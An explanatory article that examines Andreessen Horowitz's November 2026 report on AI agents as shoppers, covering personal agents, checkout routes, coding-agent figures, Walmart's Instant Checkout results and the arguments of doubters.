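# The "Business-to-Agent" Economy: Andreessen Horowitz's November 2026 Report on AI Agents as Buyers

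## What Andreessen Horowitz published in November 2026

Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, is a California venture capital firm that raises money from large investors and buys stakes in young technology companies. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded it in 2009. The firm also publishes essays on where its partners think technology markets are heading. In November 2026, partners Olivia Moore and Justine Moore wrote a pair of articles about AI agents as buyers. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in several steps, instead of only answering a question.

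In the first article, *Welcome to the B2A Economy*, published on 11 November, Moore and Moore (2026) argued that agents will increasingly decide which products people use, which services they subscribe to and where their money goes, and that companies that spent years keeping bots off their sites will have to compete for the bots' business. The second, *Welcome to the B2A Economy: How Agents Buy* (2026), came out on 23 November and reported a large test of shopping agents. The firm published it as a newsletter titled "How to Win Bots and Influence Purchases", according to EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026).

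Andreessen Horowitz advises sellers to make a product visibly the best answer to a particular need, because agents tend to fall back on the same few picks when a request is broad. The product's page should be easy for software to read and explicitly state the price, features and any restrictions. Return terms and a trustworthy name also matter, sometimes more than a lower price.

### The name and where it comes from

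B2A stands for business-to-agent, modeled on B2B (selling to businesses) and B2C (selling to consumers). The usual trade term is agentic commerce, meaning shopping in which an AI agent does some or all of the finding, comparing and paying. Moore and Moore use B2A more broadly. *B2A崛起！Agent 14大应用与Infra赛道一文看懂* (江, 2026), a summary of the first article for Chinese readers, reports their view that "AI e-commerce" is too narrow a label because agents also choose software. An agent that builds a website for someone has to choose a database and a hosting company, and those companies gain a customer without a salesperson's involvement.

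Textbooks on electronic commerce use B2A in an older sense, business-to-administration, which means a company's dealings with public bodies. The idea of machines as customers also predates the articles. Don Scheibenreif and Mark Raskino, analysts at the research firm Gartner, called them "machine customers" in their 2023 book *When Machines Become Customers*.

a16z's closest precursor to the report is a 2025 essay on generative engine optimization (GEO), published at the web address "geo-over-seo". GEO means changing web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it more often, much as search engine optimization (SEO) tries to raise a page in Google's results. Moore and Moore treat B2A as the next stage. They write that GEO "largely stops at discovery", since a person takes over once the product has been mentioned. An agent also weighs the options and completes the purchase or sign-up,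 so a seller has more points at which to win or lose the sale.

The firm had also published on part of this subject in September. In *Who Gets Paid When AI Does the Shopping?*, Immerman and Rodriguez (2026) imagined an assistant that orders dinner. It knows the user's budget, diet and arrival time, picks a restaurant, places the order through the restaurant's own software and books a courier. The user never opens a marketplace (a site with many sellers, such as Amazon or Booking.com) and never sees an advertisement there. Immerman and Rodriguez asked who keeps the profit. The November articles are addressed to sellers who want AI agents to choose them, as the assistant chose the restaurant.

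### Recommending and acting

Most people have encountered AI shopping as a chatbot that suggests, say, three pairs of headphones and lets them click on one. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, distinguishes chatbots, which answer questions and retrieve information, from agents, which take steps on the user's behalf. For example, an agent can send an email reply as well as draft it.

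For shopping, it is more useful to ask who chooses the product. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026), an economic model of AI shopping, separates "assistance", where the AI system draws up a list and the consumer picks from it, from "delegation", where the agent picks the product and the consumer only approves or refuses the purchase. Whether it is fair to say "the agent decided" under delegation therefore depends on how often people refuse. Someone who approves every suggestion within two seconds has given up more of the decision than someone who reads the page first.

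Much of the evidence about AI and shopping concerns AI referrals rather than either kind of agent purchase. In a referral, a person reaches a shop's site from an AI assistant, then decides and pays for themselves. Retailers judge these visits by their conversion rate, the share that end in a purchase. Moore and Moore cite referral figures and agent traffic together to support one thesis, and the two are easy to confuse. A high conversion rate among referred visitors shows that the people AI systems send to shops are good customers.

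### Four personal agents

The second article rests mainly on tests of four products that were only months old: Grok Bot, Instinct, Muse and Dots. Each is a personal agent, meaning it acts for a user across email, calendar, websites and payments.

Grok Bot was the first to appear publicly. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) announced a beta version on 11 August for paying subscribers to Grok, the company's chatbot, and to Cursor, a coding tool. Each user's bots share a cloud computer, sign in to the tools the user already has and check with the user when something needs approval. The marketing emphasised office work, and did so even more with the full release on 2 November. *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), published by the same company under the altered name SpaceXSI, is mostly about bots that whole teams share in Slack and Microsoft Teams. This focus on office work makes Grok Bot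 a slightly odd choice for a consumer shopping test.

Instinct has no clear launch date. ClawBeat's *Two new AI assistants have Silicon Valley buzzing* (2026) described it on 21 August as invite-only and still in stealth. Its maker is Spear Street Technology of San Francisco, which Noah Shinn, a former researcher at the AI company Sierra, registered in April 2026, according to Vellum, citing Forbes. The Information's *Personal AI App Instinct Faces Compute Crunch* calls the start-up a year old, so work may have begun before it was registered. Instead of an app, Instinct has its own phone number, mailbox and cloud computer, and users text it, call it or forward it emails, as Huxiu's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026) explains. On 28 September the company raised $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion, up from $2.5 billion a month earlier (see also Dotson's *Everyday personal AI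 assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*, 2026). New users still needed an invitation code.

Muse is the mass-market agent. Meta introduced it in *Introducing Muse* (2026), dated 8 September, and opened it to adults in the United States through its own app or WhatsApp, free for most uses. It is separate from Muse Wonder, a model Meta released in October. Muse runs on what Meta calls a Secure VM, an isolated computer in the company's cloud that holds both the agent and the user's data.

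OpenAI's Dots also dates from September. According to 江, it has a cloud computer that works around the clock, plug-ins for more than 4,000 apps and a memory that adapts to the user's habits.

### One order, two routes

One request in the a16z test was for noise-cancelling headphones under $150. If a user sends it to Muse and the shop has made no special arrangements for agents, Muse has to rely on browser use, which means reading the site's pages, clicking and filling in forms as a person would.

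1. The user types the request into the Muse app or WhatsApp.
2. Muse checks what it has stored about this user. Perhaps she once mentioned that she wears glasses and that tight headphones hurt.
3. It searches. Moore and Moore found that Muse almost always starts with Meta's own product catalogue and only sometimes goes on to the open web.
4. It opens a few product pages. These are the shortlist, the small set of products an agent actually examines before it picks one.
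5. It compares them, largely on price and reviews, and chooses.
6. It puts the headphones in the shop's basket and logs in if the shop requires an account. Meta says passwords sit in secure storage where Muse can use them without seeing them.
7. It stops and asks the user to approve the purchase. A second agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, has to clear anything Muse sends out to the internet.
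8. It pays. Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, generates a card number that works once, and the user's real card details stay hidden from the shop.

A good chatbot could have done much the same up to the fifth step. Orders tend to stall at the login, because many sites use puzzles (CAPTCHAs) to keep software out. *Agents Promise to Remake the Web* (Weber, Hillier and Renbarger, 2026) reported that early users of Instinct complained about it repeatedly asking them to solve these puzzles. Password managers have begun to help with the rest of the login. According to 江, 1Password released a version for agents on 22 October that, once the user agrees, fills in a password without showing it to the agent.

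An agent can also place the same order through a connector, a direct link that lets it use another company's service without its web pages. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for joining AI systems to outside tools. The agent still receives the request and checks the stored preferences, but it then searches by querying a product feed, a structured file of a seller's products, prices, stock and terms. It draws its shortlist from the data returned and sends the order through the same link. The agent has no puzzle to solve and needs no new login, since the user gave the service permission when she connected it.

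Payment can also run over a connector. Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* is a virtual card that customers create after linking an AI agent to the company's banking service by MCP. They can require their approval for each purchase and set a monthly limit. If per-purchase approval is off, step seven is skipped and the limit is the main remaining check. Card networks are more cautious. Fortune (2026) listed the safeguards in Visa and OpenAI's payments partnership, announced in June, as spending limits, required approval steps and a set of approved merchants.

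Moore and Moore say most agent traffic still goes through the browser, though they expect connectors to grow into something like an app store for agents. In *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, Copes (2026) favours connectors, recommending a plug-in whenever there is one and the browser for visual work. The difference matters to sellers because an agent can use the browser without anyone's permission, at least until the shop notices and objects, whereas a connector exists only if the seller or its platform has built one. Weber and colleagues report that on 21 September Shopify, whose software runs online shops for other companies, announced a deal to let Muse check out across the shops on its platform. On 10 November, the day before the first a16z article, OpenAI opened a service through which companies can claim their business in ChatGPT and upload product feeds.

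### Who gains if sellers believe it

Both organisations behind the November test earn money if sellers take the thesis seriously. a16z invests in AI companies, and in late August George and Raghuram (2026) announced in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform* that the firm was expanding its fund for more mature start-ups. Many other investors are making the same bet. In *Investors Are Betting on Agents That Shop for You*, Renbarger (2026) found venture capitalists backing the payment systems and other infrastructure that shopping agents would need, well before it was clear that people would trust an agent with a credit card.

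Some of a16z's ties go beyond a general interest in AI. To show how agents buy software, Moore and Moore asked ChatGPT to make a video advertisement with plug-ins from Krea, Descript and ElevenLabs, and ChatGPT persuaded them to buy a paid Descript plan. a16z has invested in all three companies. It has also invested in OpenAI and in xAI, which makes Grok, and Marc Andreessen joined the board of Facebook, now Meta, in 2008. For Instinct, the fourth agent, Huxiu names Sequoia, Benchmark and Coatue, not a16z, as the investors in the latest round.

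The firm's partner in the tests, The Prompting Company, has the more direct stake. It sells brands help with getting recommended by AI systems, so a finding that agents respond to what sellers put on their pages also helps promote its services. The second article links to the company's website and lists its customers, including NVIDIA, Databricks and Google, whose Gemini was one of the chatbots compared. That exposure has commercial value, since a16z says its daily newsletter has a quarter of a million subscribers and tells companies that work with it on an essay that it can guarantee them distribution.

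This matters for decisions that required judgement, such as which requests to test and which results to publish, but it doesn't make the numbers wrong. The Prompting Company would have found it awkward to publish a test showing that agents chose at random or ignored product pages. The concern applies somewhat less to the spending figures in the second article, because they come from YipitData, a separate firm that tracks what consumers buy, and record purchases that real users made outside the test.

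## The case that agents are becoming customers

Moore and Moore define a platform shift as a change that gives people new things to do and businesses a new way to reach them. The web and the smartphone did both. The web let a shop open a storefront that anyone could visit, and the smartphone let people carry that storefront with them. By this definition, AI is only half a platform shift, because it has greatly expanded what people can do but hasn't yet given companies much of a new way to reach customers. Moore and Moore consider this a big reason why consumer AI products other than ChatGPT have struggled to spread.

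Agents could supply the missing half. To do that, they first have to be able to use a shop, and this part of the argument is well supported. OSWorld-Verified is a standard test of how well an AI system operates a real desktop computer. *Can Agents Use a Computer Yet?* (Serafini, Amble and Zhou, 2026), another a16z article, puts the best score at 85% of tasks in June 2026, up from 42% a year earlier. Human testers complete about 72%.

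An agent that can finish a task also makes many of the choices involved. Someone who has an agent book her hotel room may never see the hotel's site, with its photographs and upgrade offers, so the hotel has to persuade the agent instead.

Moore and Moore expect agents to match buyers with products better than search engines or advertisements do, because agents know more about the buyer. A search engine works largely from a few typed words, whereas a personal agent can also use the buyer's calendar, old receipts and stored preferences. In tests that Moore and Moore reported, small details in the request changed which product agents chose. Agents asked for general graphic design software picked Canva in 78% of runs and never picked Adobe, but they picked Adobe every time the request mentioned professional-level output. A seller whose product suits one kind of buyer could therefore reach exactly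 those buyers.

The report's evidence that this already works is weaker. It consists largely of figures on AI referrals. Visitors referred by AI buy more often than others, but someone who has just spent ten minutes telling an AI which headphones she wants was probably close to buying anyway.

The last step concerns companies that keep agents out. According to 江, many large companies do so because they fear fraud and chargebacks (payments a bank reverses after a cardholder disputes them). If agents bring in good customers, each order a shop turns away can go to a competitor that lets agents in. Immerman and Rodriguez apply similar reasoning to Amazon, which had just banned Muse. They argue that an assistant can squeeze Amazon's profits without owning a warehouse if it becomes the place where people decide what to buy. The pressure works only on goods that shoppers can get elsewhere, so a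 shop that is the only seller of something can block agents and probably keep the customer.

Moore and Moore say all this depends on agents catching on with ordinary consumers. In September 2026 that still looked some way off for shopping. 鲍, in *“个人AI代理”凭什么收费？*, reported on an a16z podcast with David Pawlan, whose company Assistant Benchmark tracks 122 AI assistants and has a16z as an investor. Pawlan said the everyday uses were paperwork (sorting email, filling in forms), scheduling between agents, and coding. People talk about travel the most, but they don't travel often. He thinks most consumers care little about getting 10% more done and will adopt agents for what feels like free money, such as a refund claimed when an air fare drops. Claiming refunds isn't buying, but it may get people used to letting software handle their money.

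### Who would gain

Moore and Moore name four groups that could benefit. The most obvious is the companies that make agents and the models behind them. Moore and Moore expect nearly every product to start working as an agent. They single out ChatGPT, which has 1.2 billion weekly users, and OpenAI could offer them an agent.

They also expect products that could not have existed before, just as Amazon could not have existed without the internet or Uber without the mobile phone. Their guesses include small businesses that run themselves, marketplaces in which AI matches buyers with sellers, and "auto-optimizers", software that keeps monitoring something and adjusting it, though they admit the details are hard to predict. On the podcast, Pawlan gave the example of an auto-optimizer user whose water bill fell by half after he connected Grok Bot to his garden sprinklers and a weather service.

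Established companies can gain too if they adapt their products and pages to agents, and GEO is a way to do this. Agents also need their own infrastructure, since payment systems, fraud checks, phone lines and email are all built for human users. Moore and Moore say these systems already show strain at fairly low volumes. One supplier, Exa, sells web search to AI applications. 江, citing the research firm Sacra, says Exa's monthly searches doubled from about one billion in April to two billion in October.

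Infrastructure looks like the safest of these bets. Exa earns money whenever an agent searches, even for work that never leads to a purchase. Established sellers face more risk, because a company whose agent chooses products can charge them for access to the agent.

### Coding agents as the precedent

The best evidence for the argument comes from software, where coding agents often set up the services that a new website or app runs on. The report lists figures that five companies serving these agents have published about their own services.

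GitHub, where programmers store and share code, has the broadest figure. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) puts GitHub's September count at 110 million, about six times the March count. Moore and Moore write that agents generate most of the code that companies put into production. GitHub's share is lower, and it covers first drafts, which people may rewrite or throw out.

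Supabase and Neon both rent out databases. In June 2026, Supabase (2026) said that "some sort of AI tool" launched more than 60% of its new databases, and that database launches had grown 600% in a year. In *Announcing Multigres to scale Postgres for the largest workloads on the planet* (2026), Supabase's chief executive, Paul Copplestone, credited agents with the majority and named Anthropic's Claude Code as the largest contributor since January.

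Neon's figure is a year older. When the data company Databricks agreed to buy Neon in May 2025, it reported that AI agents had automatically created more than 80% of the databases there, according to PYMNTS's *Databricks Boosts AI Agent Business With $1 Billion Neon Purchase*. Ali Ghodsi, who runs Databricks, said in CRN's *Databricks $1B Neon Buy To Build World’s ‘Best Postgres’ Tech, CEOs Explain* that code, rather than humans, had created four out of five. His description is looser because code includes ordinary scripts, which created databases long before AI agents existed.

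Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, said in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of its deployments (new versions put online), up from less than 3% six months before. According to 江, a later Vercel figure, from October, showed that agent-triggered deployments had risen 28-fold in twelve months. The two figures are compatible, because going from under 3% to over half means the agents' share grew more than sixteenfold, before counting any growth in total deployments.

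Agents account for nearly 40% of traffic to Stripe's documentation, the pages that explain how to build with its payment tools. Their share was under 5% a year earlier, according to Stripe's *Developer keynote*. Banna reports in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that agents also send 70% of the requests for Stripe's resources that arrive through its command-line tool, which programmers use by typing instructions. Mintlify, which hosts documentation for many firms, put agents at 78% of its traffic in November 2026. But this figure compares 222 million agent requests with 62 million human visits, and a human visit lasts over four minutes on average and may include several pages.

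So agents are now heavy users of these services, but it is less clear that they are customers. The companies counted drafts, databases, deployments and page views, none of which is a purchase. Some don't involve a choice by the agent either. Supabase says that most AI app builders, which turn a plain description into a working app, use its databases. When a new app on one of these builders needs a database, the agent opens one with Supabase because the people who run the builder have already chosen it.

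A general coding agent such as Claude Code has more freedom to choose, so The Information's October article, *Why Coding Agents Are Choosing Vercel as Often as Humans Do*, is closer to evidence that agents make their own selections. If their picks match people's, that may be because the models learned from code that people wrote. A company could then do well with agents mainly because it was already popular with programmers.

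Revenue has also grown much more slowly than the number of databases. Sacra estimates that Supabase went from about 8 million databases to 50 million in a year, and that coding agents create roughly 70% of the new ones. Annualised revenue rose from $101 million at the end of 2025 to $251 million at the end of October 2026. That is about $5 a year per database, so many databases probably bring in nothing. Sacra's *Supabase at $170M/year growing 221% YoY* estimates revenue per customer at roughly $700 a year and reports that it has stayed flat, so growth has come from more customers rather than larger bills. Still, revenue more than doubled in ten months, which gives a company in Supabase's position a strong reason not to make its product hard for agents to use, whoever pays.

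Even in software, agents can't yet manage the whole purchase. Banna says they can write code and connect it to Stripe without help, but often still can't set up accounts, handle passwords or link services together. Banna was announcing Stripe Projects, a tool meant to fix this. It lets an agent set up services from 49 providers, and the developer sets a spending cap for each one.

Moore and Moore expect this to spread far beyond programmers. Software developers make up less than 1% of the world's workforce, 江 notes in summarising their case. If agents working for so few people can do this much for database companies, the effect should be far larger once everyone else has agents too.

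### Buying software inside ChatGPT

The video advertisement that Moore and Moore made with ChatGPT is a small example of such a purchase outside programming. ChatGPT passed the work between Krea (image and video generation), Descript (editing recordings) and ElevenLabs (synthetic voices). It sold Moore and Moore the paid Descript plan to finish the job.

The example demonstrates an upgrade well, but Moore and Moore had named the tools themselves, so ChatGPT never had to choose Descript over a rival. That hardly matters to Descript, which made a sale when the customer most wanted the product to work. One run isn't enough to establish whether the paid plan was necessary, or whether ChatGPT would have steered another user the same way.

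OpenAI has been making this kind of sale easier. Sign in with ChatGPT lets a person log in to another company's product with her ChatGPT identity, much like a Google login. Moore and Moore describe such arrangements as a way for users to "lend" their identity or tokens to other products to get a task done. "Tokens" here probably means access tokens, the digital keys that let one program act inside another. It could also mean the units in which AI companies measure and bill usage, in which case a user could run another product's AI features on an allowance she already pays for.

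Businesses in ChatGPT, the listing service for sellers that OpenAI opened in November, also shows companies how users interact with them in ChatGPT. This is useful because a shop can watch what visitors do on its own site but normally knows very little about what a chatbot told them beforehand.

With both products in place, OpenAI would hold the buyer's login and the seller's catalogue. Ragsdale dislikes that arrangement. In *'Open Agentic Commerce' and the end of ads*, published on the site of a16z's crypto arm, Ragsdale compares checkout in ChatGPT to AOL, the 1990s online service that offered its subscribers a curated slice of the internet. Ragsdale would rather have open payment standards that let an agent buy from any seller without anyone's approval, and expects them to replace advertising, which relies on distracting people in a way that doesn't work on software. But an agent that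 ignores banner adverts could still favour sellers who pay its maker for placement. The essay also promotes AgentCash, a payment product for agents.

Moore and Moore think agents will eventually find and install the tools they need on their own. Their closest current example is a Claude feature that lets a company's administrator connect plug-ins for the whole organisation. But there a person chooses once for every employee, which is how companies have bought software for decades.

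### From databases to headphones

Agents may come to buy consumer goods as they do software if the two kinds of decision are similar enough. The first difference is how easily a mistake can be undone. Neon's customers run thousands of temporary databases and pay roughly in proportion to the queries they make, according to Gilbane's *Databricks to acquire Neon* (2025). An agent can open a database, find it unsuitable and delete it at little cost, whereas unwanted headphones have to be repacked and mailed back.

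Over a longer period, the database becomes harder to replace than the headphones. Moving two years of customer records is painful for a business, while the owner of the headphones can buy another brand next time. Software companies therefore have more to gain than most shops from being an agent's first pick, so their eagerness to attract agents is a poor guide to how eager a headphone maker should be.

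Prices differ as well. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of the headless merchant* describes a marketplace of more than 60 services for agents, including company filing searches and image generation. In its first week, 894 agents made over 31,000 transactions, at between $0.003 and $35 per request. That is about 35 purchases per agent, too many for anyone to approve one at a time, and at the lower prices a wrong one costs almost nothing, so it is reasonable to set a budget and let the agent buy without review. A household makes far fewer purchases of $150, and reading a page before approving one is worth the minute it takes, though groceries and printer ink are more like the software case.

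A developer who asks for a working website may not care which database it uses, so the agent can choose freely as long as the site works. But a shopper usually cares about the product itself, and often works out what she wants by looking at several. If she delegates the purchase to an agent, she has to know what she wants in advance and tell it. The Canva and Adobe result also suggests a drawback, since a user who forgets to mention that the work is professional may get a different product from the one she needed.

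The widest gap is in checking the result. A coding agent can run the program it wrote, and if the database connection fails, it gets an error message and tries again. Serafini and colleagues interviewed companies that use agents for office work and concluded that agents currently suit tasks where software can confirm success at once and a failure does little harm. They describe an agent that files an insurance claim and gets a "received" confirmation. Two days later, someone at the insurer phones the office to confirm a policy number. The agent never learns of the call, and the claim stalls. Even with code, where checks are plentiful, Stripe has people review and approve its own agents' changes.

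As with the insurance claim, shoppers often learn only later whether a purchase was right. The confirmation page looks the same whether or not the headphones will pinch. Vercel's *Agents are users, so your software needs evals* describes an agent that orders a hot latte for someone who wanted an iced one. The order goes through, and the shop's records show nothing wrong.

Better data can prevent some of these mistakes. Vercel imagines a customer who wants a large iced latte by nine o'clock for under $8, including the tip. One café's ice machine is broken. Another lists the drink at $7.50, but tax and tip bring it to $9.27, and a third can't have it ready until 9:20. An agent that can see those facts can rule out all three cafés before it pays. With the right data, an agent can also check that a printer cartridge fits a particular model or that a flight lands before a meeting. The software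 precedent should apply best to purchases like these. It applies much less well to a jacket, because an agent can't learn from a product page whether the buyer will like how she looks in it.

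## The case that people still make the purchase

Daniel Danker, who runs AI product development at Walmart, thinks most shopping is more like buying a jacket than a printer cartridge. He told investors on 4 March 2026 that people still love going to stores after 30 years of online retail because they enjoy seeing the options and choosing between them. He doesn't expect them to hand over those choices for clothes, beauty products or things for the home, according to Walmart's transcript of the talk, *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026* (2026). Danker likes AI shopping in general and says it will help Walmart grow, but he objects to a computer shopping in the customer's place, which he would rather call "robotic commerce".

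Part of the disagreement is over what it means for an agent to make a purchase decision. It can mean any of four things:

1. Finding options. The agent searches and comes back with headphones the user had never heard of.
2. Narrowing them. It drops most of what it found and presents three pairs.
3. Choosing one. It settles on a single pair, and the user at most says yes or no.
4. Paying without further approval. It places the order, and the user finds out from the receipt.

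In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) distinguishes paying from choosing: "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." An agent can pay without having chosen much. A coffee subscription, for example, charges a customer every month without asking, but she picked the coffee. An agent can also choose a pair of headphones and still need her fingerprint before it pays.

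### What the doubters grant

Danker grants that AI can find products and narrow them down. Walmart sells a lot of tires this way through its shopping assistant, Sparky. Few people know what to type into a search box when they need tires, so Sparky asks what car they drive, how many tires they need and whether they can wait until tomorrow, then shows what is available.

He sees the largest role for agents in what he calls chores, and he has no doubt that hands-off agents will take over some of them. If a household replaces its laundry detergent every 56 days and 53 have passed, Sparky can offer to add a bottle to the cart. Danker describes this kind of buying as a more sophisticated repeat order. The household has already chosen its detergent, so an agent that reorders it handles the payment but chooses almost nothing. A rival brand would therefore gain little from making its product page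 easier for agents to read.

He was less certain about everything else than his talk of people loving shopping suggests. When asked how much of it customers would want to automate completely, he said he didn't know, but that it was much less than the headlines implied. He also has a stake in the answer, since Walmart sells advertising to brands that want its shoppers to see their products.

Ryan King, a co-founder of the financial app Chime, makes a similar distinction. He argued at a San Francisco conference in September that consumers may trust AI with budgeting or financial advice but aren't yet comfortable letting it buy things for them (Renbarger, 2026, *Early Optimism Reigns on Agentic Commerce + Personal Agents*). Browserbase, which supplies web browsers for agents and also had a speaker at the conference, is building controls that let an agent log in to a site and look around without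 letting it buy anything.

Some people who doubt AI agents already delegate purchases to a person. Judd (2026) wrote in *here come the bots* that she books simple flights herself but leaves complicated trips from New Zealand to Michele, a human travel agent who understands airline points and will suggest landing at a different New York airport to get a newer plane. In November, Judd tried Claude's ordinary chat for such a trip and found it no more useful than Google Flights. She then asked Claude whether an agent would do better, and its answer included a warning not to let an agent book or pay on its own.

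Judd tried a chatbot that can't book, unlike Muse or Instinct, so her trial is weak evidence about what agents can do. But she clearly doesn't mind having someone else find and narrow down her flights, and an agent would have to be better than Michele to win her over.

### Instant Checkout

Walmart's sales data from a period when shoppers could pay inside ChatGPT is better evidence than King's impression of consumers or a survey, which would mostly record what people expect they would do.

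OpenAI introduced the feature, called Instant Checkout, on 29 September 2025. It launched with Etsy sellers in the United States, and OpenAI promised to add more than a million Shopify merchants soon. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, described it as a direct challenge to Google.

OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) explains how a purchase worked. When someone asked for running shoes under $100, for example, ChatGPT showed relevant products from across the web. If a product supported Instant Checkout, the user could tap "Buy" and confirm the order, shipping and payment details without leaving the chat. ChatGPT then sent the order to the merchant through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard OpenAI developed with Stripe. The merchant accepted or declined the order, charged the customer through its usual payment company, and handled delivery and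 returns. It also paid OpenAI a small fee.

ChatGPT found and narrowed down the options, while the user still chose the shoes and approved the payment. Instant Checkout tested only whether people would pay in the same place where they had asked for advice, and it handled one item at a time. OpenAI said it gave Instant Checkout products no preference in its results, although when several merchants sold the same product, it considered whether they offered Instant Checkout when ranking them.

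Walmart (2025) announced on 14 October that it would join, and said customers would be able to plan meals and restock essentials by chatting. According to Payments Dive, it joined about a month after the launch. The two things people bought most from Walmart in ChatGPT were vitamin and protein supplements. Danker guessed that these conversations began with a health question, such as what to know when starting a weight-loss drug, and only later turned to shopping.

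Danker told WIRED that the conversion rate for purchases completed inside ChatGPT was one-third of the rate when shoppers were sent to Walmart's website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

This is good evidence for the doubters, but only that shoppers were less willing to pay inside ChatGPT. It doesn't show that they disliked its suggestions, because both groups had come across the product there. The comparison also wasn't a controlled experiment. Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026) ties the lower rate to the selection of products that Walmart sold inside the chat, and shoppers who clicked through may have been looking at different goods.

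Another, more mundane explanation is that Walmart's online customers mostly buy groceries and tend to fill a cart over a week. Someone who bought a tub of protein powder through Instant Checkout had to buy it separately from everything else. Walmart evidently thought customers' accounts and carts mattered, because the replacement Danker described to investors logs customers in, adds the product to their existing cart and recognizes members, who get better prices and fees.

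By then the first version of Instant Checkout was nearing its end. Danker said on 4 March that Walmart's version would be gone within a month, and on 19 March Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that OpenAI was rethinking checkout and that Shopify had set out a new approach. OpenAI confirmed the change on 24 March in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). The first version hadn't been flexible enough, it wrote, so merchants could use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products. For Shopify merchants, this meant that customers finished the purchase in the merchant's own store, through a browser inside the ChatGPT app.

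Retailers still wanted to sell inside ChatGPT. Etsy told Modern Retail that it was working on its own ChatGPT app, which would give it more control than OpenAI's template had. Axios reported that Sephora had launched one and planned to add checkout later.

Walmart took back some of the product selection as well as the payment. Once a customer taps one of its products in ChatGPT, Sparky opens inside the chat and selects and ranks the items she sees next. Danker seems happiest to leave this part of the decision, narrowing, to software, and he wants the software to be Walmart's. But ChatGPT has already determined which retailer's product the customer sees and taps before Sparky opens, so it has influenced the sale even if she pays at Walmart's checkout.

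According to TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*, OpenAI's documentation still listed Instant Checkout as available to approved partners after the March announcement. The company's main effort in payments is now ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched on 13 November 2026 for Pro subscribers in the United States who use Dots. Instant Checkout required each merchant to connect to OpenAI's system. With the wallet, businesses can take payment through their existing systems, provided they don't block the agent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

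An agent can now do more of the work before the payment, but the user still approves every purchase by reviewing the items and the total, picking a card and confirming with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). OpenAI advertises this check as a selling point, but it expects people to delegate purchases entirely "over time" by approving them in advance within limits on spending, category or period. Reuters also describes this plan in *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

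Robinhood's card for agents already lets customers turn off the requirement to approve each purchase. The share who turn it off would be better evidence of people's willingness to delegate purchases fully than an opinion poll.

Moore and Moore can fairly reply that Instant Checkout was a chatbot feature, and that Muse, Instinct and the other agents they tested came later. They also cite spending data that already includes purchases made through these agents. But Muse normally needs the user's approval before it pays, so a completed order isn't evidence that the user delegated the whole purchase.

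### Companies before consumers

Another group of doubters accepts that agents will buy things but expects companies to hand over their purchasing before consumers do. House (2026) made this case in June in *Everyone is fighting over the wrong part of agentic commerce*. At the September conference, Ilan Zerbib, the founder of Sapiom, said that "a trillion agents" paying for software and for access to other programs would produce far more volume than consumers booking trips. Jean-Denis Greze, whose company Town sells assistants for work and would benefit from this shift, predicted that within a year people would spend 40% of their digital time at work using an assistant instead of opening apps and websites directly. He called the consumer business "a market to zero" because ordinary people rarely pay for software.

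There are good reasons to expect this sequence. Companies have often written down what people in a household just remember, such as the budget, the approved suppliers and who has to sign. Few people enjoy ordering printer paper. Employees are also used to having someone else choose for them, and many had no say in which laptop they use for work.

But not all business buying is like this. Max Rhodes of Faire, which runs a marketplace for small businesses, told the same conference that retailers won't let agents stock their stores anytime soon. Deciding which candles to sell is a large part of a gift shop owner's job, though she might well let an agent reorder till paper. So the division between companies and consumers is rough, and it may matter more whether the buyer's taste is part of what she is selling or enjoying.

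Andreessen Horowitz has little reason to dispute the order, since its strongest evidence comes from databases and web hosting. Anish Acharya, a partner at the firm, told the conference that general-purpose agents will hire specialized ones for particular jobs. If they do, both the buyer and the product would be agents.

The dispute is over whether consumers will follow, as Moore and Moore expect. Judd now accepts that AI has sped up software development astonishingly, which she hadn't foreseen, but she thinks the speedup is specific to software and explains much of the gap between Silicon Valley and everyone else. If she is right, the people building shopping agents are generalizing from software development, the job AI has changed most.

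### Saving time and saving money

The technology analyst Ben Thompson has a more basic doubt. He said on the talk show TBPN that most consumers want to pass the time rather than save it. Acharya brought this up on the a16z podcast with David Pawlan and largely agreed. Thompson's point fits what Danker says about stores. Someone who enjoys spending an evening looking at lamps would lose that enjoyment if an agent picked one in forty seconds.

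Acharya replied that American consumers also have a lot of paperwork, especially in their finances, and that some companies make their money from customers who are inattentive or don't know better. An agent could recover some of that money. Pawlan expects such "free money" to win consumers over. He described a user whose agent went through a year of receipts and filed claims on a health savings account, which Americans use to pay medical costs from untaxed income.

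This is a better argument for agents as buyers than it first appears, because it also covers switching to a cheaper phone plan or a better savings account, which hardly anyone enjoys comparing. An agent could find the options, narrow them down and make most of the choice, and the customer might be glad not to do that work. Pranav Sood, the finance chief of the payments company Airwallex, warned at the September conference that agents will hurt businesses that depend on customers not switching. Renbarger notes that investors had recently traded on the same idea, hurting banks and subscription companies.

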